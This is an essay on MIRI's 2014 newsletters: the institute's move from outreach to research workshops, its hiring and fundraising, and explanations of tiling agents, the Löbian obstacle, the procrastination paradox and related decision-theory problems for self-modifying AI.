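# MIRI's newsletters, January to June 2014: workshops, tiling agents and expert interviews

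## What did the newsletters report, and what was MIRI trying to become?

In early 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It worked only on how to make sure that machines more intelligent than people, if anyone ever builds them, act in human interests. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it changed its name in January 2013. Luke Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November and kept the post until mid-2015. These dates come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary chronology.

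Under Muehlhauser, MIRI started a monthly newsletter in July 2012, which it emailed to subscribers and posted on its blog. The early issues opened with a letter from the director. By 2014 an issue was little more than a line or two of greeting, some lists of links and Muehlhauser's signature. These issues gave little context, so their job advertisements, workshop dates and appeals for money make sense only if the reader knows that MIRI had decided a year earlier to shift from mainly doing outreach to doing mathematics.

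### From outreach to research

For its first four years the institute was just Yudkowsky, working on early theory. It began to grow in 2004, and by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach. The best-known products were the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of blog essays. Around the end of 2012, MIRI parted with much of what the public knew it for. Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit in December. At about the same time, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a group incubated by MIRI that runs workshops on reasoning, split off with its own finances.

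In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser was still judging the past year by the priorities of an August 2011 plan. He was proud that MIRI had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, though he admitted that some had been delayed until 2013.

The plan changed soon afterwards. Muehlhauser wrote in the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, a self-assessment he published in instalments, that MIRI had done enough outreach and movement-building and could now put research first. He meant "Friendly AI research", MIRI's name at the time for technical work on making smarter-than-human AI act in human interests. MIRI had to turn itself from an outreach organisation into a research institute. It also had to create the field it would work in, since hardly anyone else was studying these questions.

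MIRI's main tool was the research workshop, where its people and invited researchers spent about a week working on open problems. The model was an experiment in November 2012, when four researchers spent a week together and produced the core result of a paper on probability and logical truth. Muehlhauser wanted the 2013 workshops, and the written descriptions of open problems that went with them, to help MIRI find people to hire, expose more researchers to the problems, and make some progress on them.

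| 2013 workshop | Participants | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12 | three weeks | as many open problems as possible |
| July | 8 | one week | reasoners with limited logical knowledge; agents that reason about themselves |
| September | 11 | one week | decision theory |
| November, at Oxford | 11 | one week | as in July |
| December | 13 | one week | as in July |

MIRI held the April meeting to find out quickly which problems could be solved and which people were good at them. Only five of the twelve participants stayed for the full three weeks. Muehlhauser judged that the July meeting made less progress per day, while the December meeting produced seven short technical reports.

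Altogether 35 different researchers took part. The attendances in the table add up to 55, so a fair number came back. Fifteen had a PhD, nine of those in mathematics, and three were assistant professors or more senior. Almost all were under 30. Muehlhauser counted that as a weakness, because older researchers would know more of the related results and have more practice at getting work through peer review. He also said that the most common complaint he heard from the kind of researcher MIRI wanted to attract was that its work was not formal enough, or was too unclear to be worth deciphering.

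Between June and December 2013, MIRI received 227 serious applications to attend future workshops and judged 60 of the applicants promising. Twenty-three of those 60 attended a workshop that year, and about half of the 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI.

Muehlhauser judged that the first and third aims had been met and the second partly met. MIRI expected to hire two participants, and the meetings had produced results, but the researchers who were new to the problems did less independent work on them afterwards than he had hoped. He also estimated that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all the years before, but it had published very little before then, and he said that Yudkowsky's unpublished work from 2000 to 2012 far outweighed the 2013 output.

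At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff. Yudkowsky was the only researcher, while Muehlhauser, his deputy Louie Helm, the programme manager Malo Bourgon and the analyst Alex Vermeer worked in operations. Muehlhauser defended this ratio by arguing that people who can organise events and write grant proposals are easier to find than people who can do MIRI's kind of mathematics, so an institute should hire enough of them to keep such chores away from its researchers. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on more researchers joining.

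### The six issues

No copy of the January 2014 issue has been found, but the blog gives a fair idea of what MIRI had to tell its supporters around then. MIRI had just released the seven reports from the December workshop and closed its winter fundraiser early. On 13 January MIRI (2014) posted a record of a strategy conversation with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and five days later it announced the largest gift in its history.

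The February issue, which MIRI (2014) posted on the 17th, is the first from 2014 whose contents are known. It led with a new ebook, *Smarter Than Us: The Rise of Machine Intelligence*, which MIRI had commissioned from Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University to introduce general readers to what happens when machines overtake people in intelligence. The ebook was a piece of outreach, which MIRI had decided a year earlier to put second. The research items were two analyses, one of them an attempt to measure the size of the AI field.

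Muehlhauser's pick for the previous month's big AI news was Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind for about $400 million, along with the rumour that Google would set up an AI ethics board. He noted that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and was far from the only person at the company who took the risks seriously. He also recommended *Superintelligence*, a forthcoming book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he had already read three times.

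The most important news for the plan came in the March newsletter, where Muehlhauser reported that MIRI had hired four new researchers and scheduled its next workshop for May. The same issue listed nine new interviews with outside experts and three posts on "naturalized induction", the problem of designing a learning system that treats itself as part of the physical world it is learning about.

Two of the four new researchers, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, worked full-time on Friendly AI theory. The other two were part-time. Robby Bensinger's job was to work with Yudkowsky on written explanations of open problems, and Katja Grace studied questions about forecasting AI. She had earlier written a MIRI report on how fast algorithms improve.

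Both full-time hires had come through the workshops. Fallenstein had attended four of them and contributed to several of the results, including an approach to how a self-rewriting program can trust its next version. Soares was working at Google and started out knowing much less of the mathematics. MIRI had put a list of recommended courses and textbooks on its website in March 2013, and Soares worked through much of it, becoming good enough to be invited to the December workshop. His research and writing there impressed MIRI, and three months later he had a job offer.

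Muehlhauser (2014) announced the appointments of Fallenstein and Soares, who started in April, at a party for local supporters in mid-March. He told longtime supporters there to note the date: "March 2014, MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team." He also explained that the May workshop would admit only people who had attended one before, so that nobody would need to spend the first days catching up.

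In early April, *MIRI’s April 2014 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2014) advertised three more jobs, for a mathematics researcher, a science writer and an executive assistant. Each job addressed a point in Muehlhauser's review of 2013. The assistant would keep chores away from researchers and executives. The writer would help with the complaint about clarity and also save researchers time. A paper explaining one open problem, "tiling agents", had taken them about two months, and MIRI wanted other people to do more of the explaining. The issue also invited workshop applications on a rolling basis. It still reported press coverage, with one interview in which Helm explained why Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics would not work as machine ethics, and another with Muehlhauser, who complained that the interviewer's editing had introduced several errors.

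*MIRI’s May 2014 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2014), dated 1 May, opened with news of a contest on 6 May that would offer more than $250,000 in prizes and matching funds, from sources that would not normally give to MIRI. It also listed a new paper on the track record of famous AI predictions, twelve more interviews, and four new games for Botworld, a simulated world of robots that MIRI's researchers had built. By 1 June the contest was over, and Muehlhauser (2014), in *MIRI’s June 2014 Newsletter*, called it a big success, "especially for MIRI". In the same issue, MIRI (2014) announced two new technical papers, one of them accepted for a workshop at AAAI-14, a large AI conference.

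### Paying for it

MIRI hired researchers in March 2014 after an unusually good winter of fundraising. MIRI (2013) had opened a matching challenge that was to run until 15 January 2014. The investor Peter Thiel, who had backed the institute since 2006, would add one dollar for every dollar donated. He would add three for every dollar from "new large donors", those who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least that much. Thiel would contribute at most $250,000, and MIRI did not expect to reach that cap unless many people took up the triple match.

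According to MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013), the challenge finished three weeks early, thanks largely to ten new large donors. Ten gifts at the $5,000 minimum would by themselves have drawn $150,000 of Thiel's money, which helps explain why the drive reached its cap so quickly. The donation that completed it came from Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician whose work on cooperation between programs had come out of the workshops. MIRI then advised anyone still deciding between the two organisations to give to CFAR.

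The other windfall was about $525,000 in XRP, the digital currency of the Ripple payment network, from Jed McCaleb, who created Ripple and founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. Muehlhauser told CoinDesk, in *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, that he had written to McCaleb late in 2013 for advice on accepting XRP donations, not knowing that McCaleb followed MIRI's research. McCaleb replied that he had been thinking of making one.

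The sources disagree about the date of the gift. Timelines gives an approximate date of January 2014, while MIRI counts the gift in 2013. MIRI's accounting partly explains the difference. Its winter fundraisers straddle the new year, so its review of "2013" counted everything from March 2013 to the end of February 2014, which would include a January gift. But MIRI's later review of 2014, which uses calendar years, also counts the gift in 2013. Most likely, McCaleb gave in the last weeks of 2013 and Timelines took its date from the mid-January announcement.

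When MIRI (2014) announced the gift of XRP on 18 January, it said that the gift and the winter fundraiser together should pay for the beginnings of a full-time research team. Muehlhauser later wrote that the donation had let the research programme advance faster than he had planned. Holding a volatile currency carried some risk, and MIRI began selling. By late March 2014 it had sold about a quarter of its XRP for some $227,000, at a much higher price than it had used to value the gift.

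The fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) covers the year to February 2014. Besides McCaleb's gift, MIRI received $250,000 from Thiel, $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and $690,000 from other individuals and their employers' matching schemes. Donations in kind worth $89,000 and a few small items brought the total to roughly $1.66 million, nearly a third of it from McCaleb. Foundations had given nothing, although several grant applications were pending. Muehlhauser set a goal of $1.7 million for the next year and warned that MIRI might well miss it. Without another gift like McCaleb's, MIRI would have to raise about 50% more from everybody else, even though the goal was close to the previous year's income.

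Muehlhauser had asked MIRI's larger donors how they first heard of it. Of the roughly 35 who answered, 21 had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on the blogs Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI had loyal supporters but very little reach beyond them. People without long exposure to MIRI's kind of ideas hardly ever became donors, and it had more or less given up asking them for money straight away.

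SV Gives, short for Silicon Valley Gives, was a 24-hour fundraiser for local charities on 6 May 2014. Its rules suited MIRI. Each hour, the charity with the most individual donors won $2,000, and the minimum gift was $10. Larger gifts didn't improve a charity's chances of winning, so a small charity with keen supporters could beat a much richer one. The count restarted every hour, so a charity could improve its chances by concentrating on the hours when other charities' supporters were asleep.

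MIRI asked supporters to give $10 in every hour they were awake, and it published a ranked list of hours to aim for, beginning with 1 a.m. Pacific time. It made a special appeal to supporters abroad, who would be awake while California slept. According to one supporter following the leaderboard, MIRI and a rival each had about 34 donors in the first hour. At $10 each, about $350 in gifts could win a $2,000 prize. MIRI could not have won the same prize if it had been awarded for the largest total raised.

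Supporters reported that the organisers had mistakenly limited each charity to one hourly prize, and that MIRI got them to correct the mistake and then won about twenty. The separate pool of matching funds, which all the charities shared, ran out fast.

MIRI reported in its review of 2014 that it took in about $175,000 on the day. About $63,000 of that was prizes and matching funds from donors who would not otherwise have contributed. If the count of twenty hourly wins is right, those prizes alone account for $40,000. The $63,000 matters most because some of the remaining $112,000 would surely have arrived later anyway, since MIRI had urged anyone who planned to give at least $10 that year to do it on 6 May. The same doubt applies to the winter challenge, where the matching money came from a man who was already one of MIRI's main backers. Through SV Gives, MIRI raised money from outsiders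 without first having to persuade them that superintelligent machines were worth worrying about, which it had found very difficult.

The contest also brought in most of the year's new donors, nearly all of whom gave small amounts, and some lapsed donors returned. But the outside prizes and matches made up only about 5 per cent of the $1,237,557 MIRI raised in 2014. The summer matching challenge raised about $400,000, and the next winter's raised about $200,000. The Thiel Foundation gave about $150,000 on top of its matching funds, and McCaleb made another gift, of about $105,000. Excluding both of McCaleb's large gifts, income rose slightly from the year before.

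The total still fell far short of the $1.7 million goal. Muehlhauser attributed this to MIRI's decision, soon after setting the goal, to focus on recruiting researchers instead of raising money, which he thought was the right choice.

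## Why did proof-based agents have trouble trusting their successors?

MIRI's open problem of "tiling agents" concerns machines that improve themselves. Suppose an AI repeatedly rewrites its own code, with each version producing the next. If every rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. Testing each version on sample problems might lower the 1%, but the risk would still add up. Proofs avoid this problem because anything proved from true axioms is true, no matter how many rewrites have come before. So Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) whether a machine that relies on proofs could approve its own next version.

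MIRI's researchers treated a machine that changes its own code as an agent that builds another agent, its successor, and hands over to it. An agent "tiles" if its decision rule approves successors that use the same rule, so that the design can repeat indefinitely. One reader of the draft objected that a self-improving AI might make a few large changes instead of a long series of small ones. The researchers agreed that it might, but replied that no change, large or small, should force the machine to alter its goals or the mathematics it believes.

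### The obstacle

The agent in the model has a goal, G, and a formal theory, T, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. T contains at least Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA is enough to reason about agents because logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein restated the decision rule, which is that the agent takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that, if it takes the action, G comes about.

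Now suppose the action is "build a successor that also uses T". The parent can't approve a smarter successor by working out everything it will do and checking each action, because if the parent could do that, the successor would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict machines smarter than themselves. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gave the name "Vingean reflection" to reasoning about a smarter successor without knowing its specific actions beforehand. They wrote that existing methods could verify that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general that has to run a whole war would be an entirely different problem.

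The 2013 paper had already described the problem, but the phrase "Vingean reflection" probably came into use after the newsletters of early 2014. MIRI was using it by the time of this technical agenda, which it numbered among its 2014 reports, though the text now in circulation cites papers from 2015 and must be a revision. The wiki page *Tiling agents* lists a post by Soares with "Vingean Reflection" in its title, dated 15 January 2015.

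Since the parent can't check the successor's actions one by one, it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action *b* only if it has found a proof in T that *b* achieves G.
2. So if the successor takes *b*, then T proves "*b* achieves G".
3. If T proves "*b* achieves G", then *b* achieves G.
4. So whatever the successor does will achieve G.

The parent can establish the first two steps by reading the successor's code. For step 3, however, the parent, which reasons in T, would have to prove inside T that T's own conclusions about such actions are true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out in every case where it would be useful. It shows that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T already proves P.

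The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged theory can then prove that T does not prove P. This is equivalent to the enlarged theory being consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves P.

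If P is the statement "*b* achieves G", a parent that could prove step 3 for every action could also prove that every action achieves the goal, including "switch yourself off and do nothing". If T could prove the same step for all statements, it would prove every statement, including "0 = 1". The Löbian obstacle is that a proof system is unable, in the words of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), "to trust itself except when it already knows the answer".

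In *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, an interview for MIRI's blog, MIRI's director Muehlhauser (2014) asked Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, to explain the problem to people who don't know the logic. Weaver imagined wanting to build a spaceship, but only after proving that it won't blow up. The proof is tedious, so he writes a program to fill in the details, and he has already proved that the program works correctly. The program reports success. He now knows that a proof exists, but if he reasons within a fixed set of axioms, he can't conclude that the ship is safe. He has to go through the proof line by line, even though he knows that every line will be correct.

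*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) is evidence that this problem isn't limited to MIRI's agents. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers commonly model knowledge and belief with a handful of standard logics. Those logics become inconsistent for the same reason once the agents they describe can form sentences about their own knowledge or beliefs.

### Weaker successors, and chains without a bottom

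The simplest way around the obstacle is for each agent to build a successor with a weaker theory. If PA is level 0, then level 1 is PA plus the assumption, added as axioms, that everything level 0 proves is true. Level 2 has the same kind of axioms about level 1, and level 3 about level 2.

An agent A at level 3 considers building B, which uses level 2. B will act only on a level 2 proof that its action achieves G, and A has an axiom that whatever level 2 proves is true. Step 3 of the argument now works, so A builds B. By the same reasoning, B builds C at level 1, and C builds D at level 0. D can still act, since it can find proofs about its own actions, but it can't approve a successor like itself because it has no axiom that whatever PA proves is true. Starting at level 3 therefore allows three successors, and starting at level 1,000 would allow a thousand. But each successor can prove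 less than its parent, even though the goal is to build machines that get smarter.

Extending the chain down forever fails if it is defined in the obvious way, as an endless list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each consisting of PA plus axioms stating that everything the next theory proves is true. Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein showed at MIRI's December 2013 workshop that a circular definition of this type has essentially only one solution, and Stiennon wrote up the proof in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. Here the solution is a list of contradictory, and therefore useless, theories. It satisfies the definition because a theory is contradictory if its axioms state that everything a contradictory theory proves is true.

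Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found a cleverer list, in which each theory is consistent and still proves that the next one's theorems are true. But the theories are unsound, meaning they prove some false statements. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) start from the known result that no computer program can list an endless sequence of "2-consistent" theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. Any endless, computable chain in which every theory fully trusts the next must therefore contain unsound theories, so a better construction could not have fixed the problem. Weaver had suspected in 2013 that any solution would have to be slightly strange, and he told Muehlhauser that Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong had since proved a theorem making the suspicion precise.

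That leaves the option of trusting the next theory about less. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, described a construction worked out with Paul Christiano at the December workshop. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA. The theory Tₙ is PA plus one axiom:

*If the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.*

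For any particular number, say 5,000, PA can decode it and check mechanically that it isn't a proof of a contradiction. So T₅₀₀₀ proves that T₅₀₀₁ is consistent, and the same holds all along the list. But PA can't prove this for all numbers at once, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. Each agent can therefore prove that its immediate successor's theory is consistent, but it can't prove that this works for the whole sequence. This limitation keeps Löb's theorem from breaking the construction.

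The theories are consistent as long as ZFC is. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent. Some number would then be the first to code a contradiction, and the theory at that number would be just PA, because the extra axiom would add nothing. The theory before it would be PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on back to T₀, and all of these finitely many theories would be consistent. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, so ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that too, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can do that only if it is inconsistent.

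Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is weaker than knowing that its theorems are true, but it is enough for some goals. One example is "the world is not destroyed at any time", assuming that a finite calculation could settle whether the world still exists at any given moment. If the successor's theory proved this claim and the claim were false, the world would be destroyed at some moment. PA could prove that by calculation, and the successor's theory includes PA, so the theory would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore can't prove a false claim of this form. The same reasoning works for goals with a fixed deadline. It doesn't work for an open-ended goal, such as eventually curing a disease, because what happens at any single moment can't refute a false proof that the cure is coming.

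The theories get slightly weaker along the way, since each proves the consistency of the next, and the next cannot prove its own. But a theory's strength is usually measured by an infinite number called its proof-theoretic ordinal. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so by this measure the decline must stop at some point.

Fallenstein's other proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. In one version, an agent acts only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. When a successor has proved something about κ, the parent may conclude the same thing about κ − 1. So if a successor has proved itself safe for κ steps from its own start, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. The parent adds the one step it takes itself and gets κ steps again. It avoids the obstacle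 posed by Löb's theorem because it always assumes slightly less than its successor has proved. Because κ could be any number, an outside observer can see that the chain stays safe for as long as it runs.

The drawback is that the goal has to be divided into steps that can be counted with κ. Mathematical strength is a difficulty here too. Another of Fallenstein's December reports is titled "Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism". Still, Weaver preferred this approach to the others available in early 2014, including his own.

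### The button that nobody presses

Yudkowsky's "The Procrastination Paradox", one of MIRI's December reports, shows what can go wrong when every agent in an endless chain trusts the next.

In one thought experiment, there is one agent for each moment, forever, and one of them has to press a button at some time, no matter when. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or leave it alone because it has proved that some later agent will press it. Since the first agent trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, and leaves it alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses the button.

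Every agent here has proved something false, but no contradiction ever appears, because somebody might always press the button later. This is the danger of theories that are consistent but unsound. Fallenstein and Christiano's theories avoid it because their agents don't trust their successors on open-ended claims like "somebody will press the button sooner or later".

The procrastination paradox is worth studying mainly because it tests a rule for trusting successors. If the rule lets every agent pass the work on, agents can be confident that the work will get done even if none of them does it. A reader of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a later post on the same puzzle, found it hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem so unlikely and so many ways of reasoning break down in them. The paradox does disappear if there is a last agent, because that agent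 has nobody to leave the button to and so presses it. But an engineer would hardly be happy with a machine that puts off its task until the last moment.

### Five dollars or ten

The other difficulty, known as the 5-and-10 problem, arises before there is any successor. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. Vladimir Slepnev had designed an agent that tries to prove, for each action, a statement of the form "if I take this action, I get $X", and then picks the action with the highest X.

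In ordinary logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get $1" is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. So the agent may prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields $1, and so take the $5, which makes both statements true. Löb's theorem can supply the proof. If the agent searches for proofs in a suitable order, finding a proof of those two statements would lead it to take the $5, which would make them true. So the theory proves "if these statements are provable, they are true", and by Löb's theorem it proves the statements. Slepnev constructed an agent that does this, with a theory that proves nothing false.

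As Fallenstein pointed out, agents in the tiling model avoid this problem. They need a proof only about the action they actually take, and for that action the "if" part is true. But this also means they can't compare options. An agent whose goal is "at least $7" will correctly take the $10, but it would accept any other option worth at least $7 too.

Perfect maximisers can't be built, but the problem also affects more modest agents. Fallenstein considered a "meliorizer", which has a fallback option and departs from it only if it can prove that something else is better. If the fallback is the $10, the agent can still prove that the fallback yields $1, switch to the $5, and so make its own conclusion true. This is particularly awkward for self-improvement, because a program that keeps its present code until it finds something better is a meliorizer.

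### Weaver's alternative

Weaver had been working on truth and circularity for about five years when he read the tiling paper, and he immediately thought his ideas would apply to it. On the first day of the December workshop, he gave a tutorial on his response, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013).

His spaceship example suggests an easy fix, but Weaver showed that this fix isn't enough. It would let the agent build the ship if it knows that a proof of safety exists, even though it can't conclude that the ship is safe. Suppose the agent can prove that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis (at the time a famous open problem) is true, and that a proof of the ship's safety exists if the hypothesis is false. Then the agent knows that either the ship is safe or a proof of its safety exists. Either would permit it to build the ship, but it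 still can't build it because it doesn't know which is true.

Weaver therefore introduced a single notion to cover both cases. A statement is "assertible" if there is a perfect rational justification for it, whether or not that justification fits into any particular formal system. Every true statement is assertible, and an agent that knows a proof of a statement exists can conclude that the statement is assertible. If agents can act on assertible statements, the ship gets built. However, the agent may not infer that a statement is true because it is assertible. If Weaver added that inference as a general axiom, or added the law that every statement is either true or false, the paradoxes would return.

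To handle successors, Weaver used layers of assertibility. One agent might accept a statement that the ship is safe with "it is assertible that" repeated nine times in front of it. That agent can approve a successor that demands eight layers, which can approve one that demands seven. Like the earlier ladder, this sequence is finite. To make it endless, Weaver started from a "nonstandard" number of layers, which the theory treats as a whole number but which is larger than every ordinary whole number. Taking away one layer at a time never brings it down to zero, and all the agents are equally strong.

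The proposal handles the spaceship well but is less convincing for successors, because the agent never comes to believe that the ship is safe, and the endless chain depends on a device that Weaver himself described as nonstandard. Fallenstein discussed his idea of "naturalistic trust", roughly that an agent should be able to rely on a proof checked elsewhere in the world as it would on one it has checked itself, in the post *Naturalistic trust among AIs: The parable of the thesis advisor's theorem*. Weaver told Muehlhauser that the description of the problem seemed to be missing something essential, and that people should look for ways to change it. He has kept developing the logic, and in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) he proved the consistency of a system that combines assertibility with a predicate for truth.

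### What the model leaves out

No realistic AI would decide everything by proving theorems. The agents in the 2013 paper have all the time they need to search for proofs, and their world is mostly deterministic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called their extension to probability very crude, and said that the basic decision rule for a self-modifying agent that uses probabilities was still an open problem.

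Soares and Fallenstein defended their approach by arguing that a simplified problem can still be the right place to start, and they used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle search the tree of possible moves. Nobody can search the whole tree, but it would be hard to design or trust a practical chess program without that idea. The comparison is fair but limited, because Shannon's tree describes the same game that practical programs play, while nobody in 2014 could say whether trust between theorem provers had the same relation to trust between real AI systems.

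This matters most for probabilities. A proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, but new evidence can lower a probability. A parent that thinks its successor's plan is 99% likely to work can't simply carry that figure forward, because the successor will have seen things the parent has not.

It isn't clear that Löb's theorem would still be the main difficulty for agents that reason with probabilities. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, but he did not show that they would tile. Soares and Fallenstein replied to doubts of this kind that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. The two positions are compatible, because an agent that is only fairly sure of its own reasoning never asserts the step that causes trouble under Löb's theorem, while a logic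 that has to be certain about its own probabilities can run into much the same paradoxes. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* also gives grounds for hope about a system that weighs arguments and revises its estimates when it meets new ones. Such a system could plausibly change its mind on learning that a good argument exists, without seeing the argument. Only one of the seven reports from December 2013, Hahn's "Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Metamathematics", mentioned probability in its title. Demski and colleagues did not sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility until 2025.

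## What did the May 2014 workshop and that spring's papers add?

The 2013 tiling paper had left open how an agent that uses probabilities should decide whether to rewrite itself. MIRI's researchers took up that question in Berkeley from 3 to 11 May 2014, at a workshop announced as covering decision theory and tiling agents. Nine people attended, including, according to MIRI's list *Research Workshops*, all four participants in the original November 2012 experiment. Three of the nine were on MIRI's staff: Yudkowsky and the two new researchers, Fallenstein and Soares.

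The May workshop was MIRI's only research workshop in 2014, down from five in 2013. MIRI later explained that it wanted to focus on recruiting and give its researchers more time to write up existing results. It ran six introductory workshops for newcomers in 2015, but didn't resume its workshops for veterans until August 2016.

### The optimizer's curse

Yudkowsky wrote the workshop's main report, "Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers" (EU stands for expected utility). It came out in early June, just after that month's newsletter, so MIRI (2014) announced it in the July issue.

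The report treats self-modification as a series of stages. At each stage the agent makes a choice and replaces itself with a successor, which makes the next choice. The workshop's participants wanted to find conditions under which expected utility maximisers would tile. Without such conditions, a maximiser that could rewrite itself might choose a successor that doesn't maximise expected utility.

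A maximiser would not obviously want to be followed by another maximiser, because an agent can only maximise its estimates of value, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. Suppose an agent has ten options, all really worth 0, and each estimate has an independent random error drawn from the standard normal distribution, so that most estimates fall between −1 and 1. The highest of the ten will average about 1.54, so the agent will expect about 1.54 on average and get 0. This is called the optimizer's curse, and it happens because an agent that chooses the highest estimate tends to choose an option it has overestimated.

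With ten equal options, the only harm is disappointment. The harm is greater if there is an eleventh option that the agent knows is worth exactly 1. About 82% of the time, at least one of the other estimates will be above 1, and the agent will pass up a certain 1 for an option worth 0. It would do better to lower its uncertain estimates before comparing them. A parent that foresaw this wouldn't want its successor to just pick the highest estimate.

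According to MIRI's *New report*, the participants analysed one candidate condition for tiling and found that, because of the curse, maximising at each stage was not optimal. They then constructed a function, η, that should allow maximisers to tile, but described it as extremely artificial. The function suggests that tiling is possible in principle, but gives no reason to expect that any real AI's beliefs would have the required form. The participants were still looking for the exact condition.

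The workshop had also produced a short note about agents that are unsure what they ought to want, which MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced on 30 May. In that note, *Loudness*, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) assumed that the true preferences are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. But utility functions have no natural scale, so doubling every number leaves the preferences unchanged. Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. If both utility functions give 1 to the favourite and 0 to the other drink, the two drinks tie. Multiplying the coffee-lover's function by ten doesn't change what a coffee-lover prefers, but it makes coffee win. An instruction to maximise expected utility is therefore incomplete until somebody chooses the scales.

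### Agents that are part of their world

MIRI had a more developed result that spring for agents that rely on proofs, in Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). MIRI announced the paper on 6 May, the fourth day of the workshop (*New paper*, 2014).

Most formal models of AI put the agent outside its environment. It receives observations and sends back actions, but nothing in the environment can affect its inner workings. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, whose model Fallenstein and Soares adapted, compared this to the idea that the mind is separate from the body. A real AI would run on physical hardware that people could observe or interfere with, and it might eventually spread itself over many computers. Robby Bensinger's posts on naturalized induction, which the March newsletter listed, discussed how this mismatch between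 the models and a real AI affects learning. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent treats its own next version as an ordinary part of the environment, so it has to justify even leaving its code unchanged.

Their agent is a meliorizer, which departs from its fallback (doing nothing, for example) only when it has a proof that another action's expected utility is at least as high. A "suggester" proposes the action and supplies the proof, and a "verifier" checks the proof. The suggester may be very clever, but nobody has to trust it fully.

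Fallenstein and Soares proved that such an agent can approve a successor of the same design if its theory can prove three things:

1. The rewrite will install the successor, apart from a known chance that something interferes, and the agent can calculate the expected utility of both outcomes.
2. If the successor only ever used its own fallback, the rewrite would still be at least as good as the parent's fallback.
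3. Whatever the successor's theory proves is true.

Whatever the successor observes, it will either use its fallback or take an action it has proved to be at least as good. By the third condition, that action really is at least as good. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its fallback, which by the second condition is good enough for the parent.

The third condition runs into the Löbian obstacle, so if parent and successor both use ZFC, the parent can't approve even an obviously safe rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares noticed that this failure helps in the procrastination paradox, where an agent that can't justify leaving the button to its successor has to press it. Anyone who removes the obstacle must therefore also keep agents from procrastinating.

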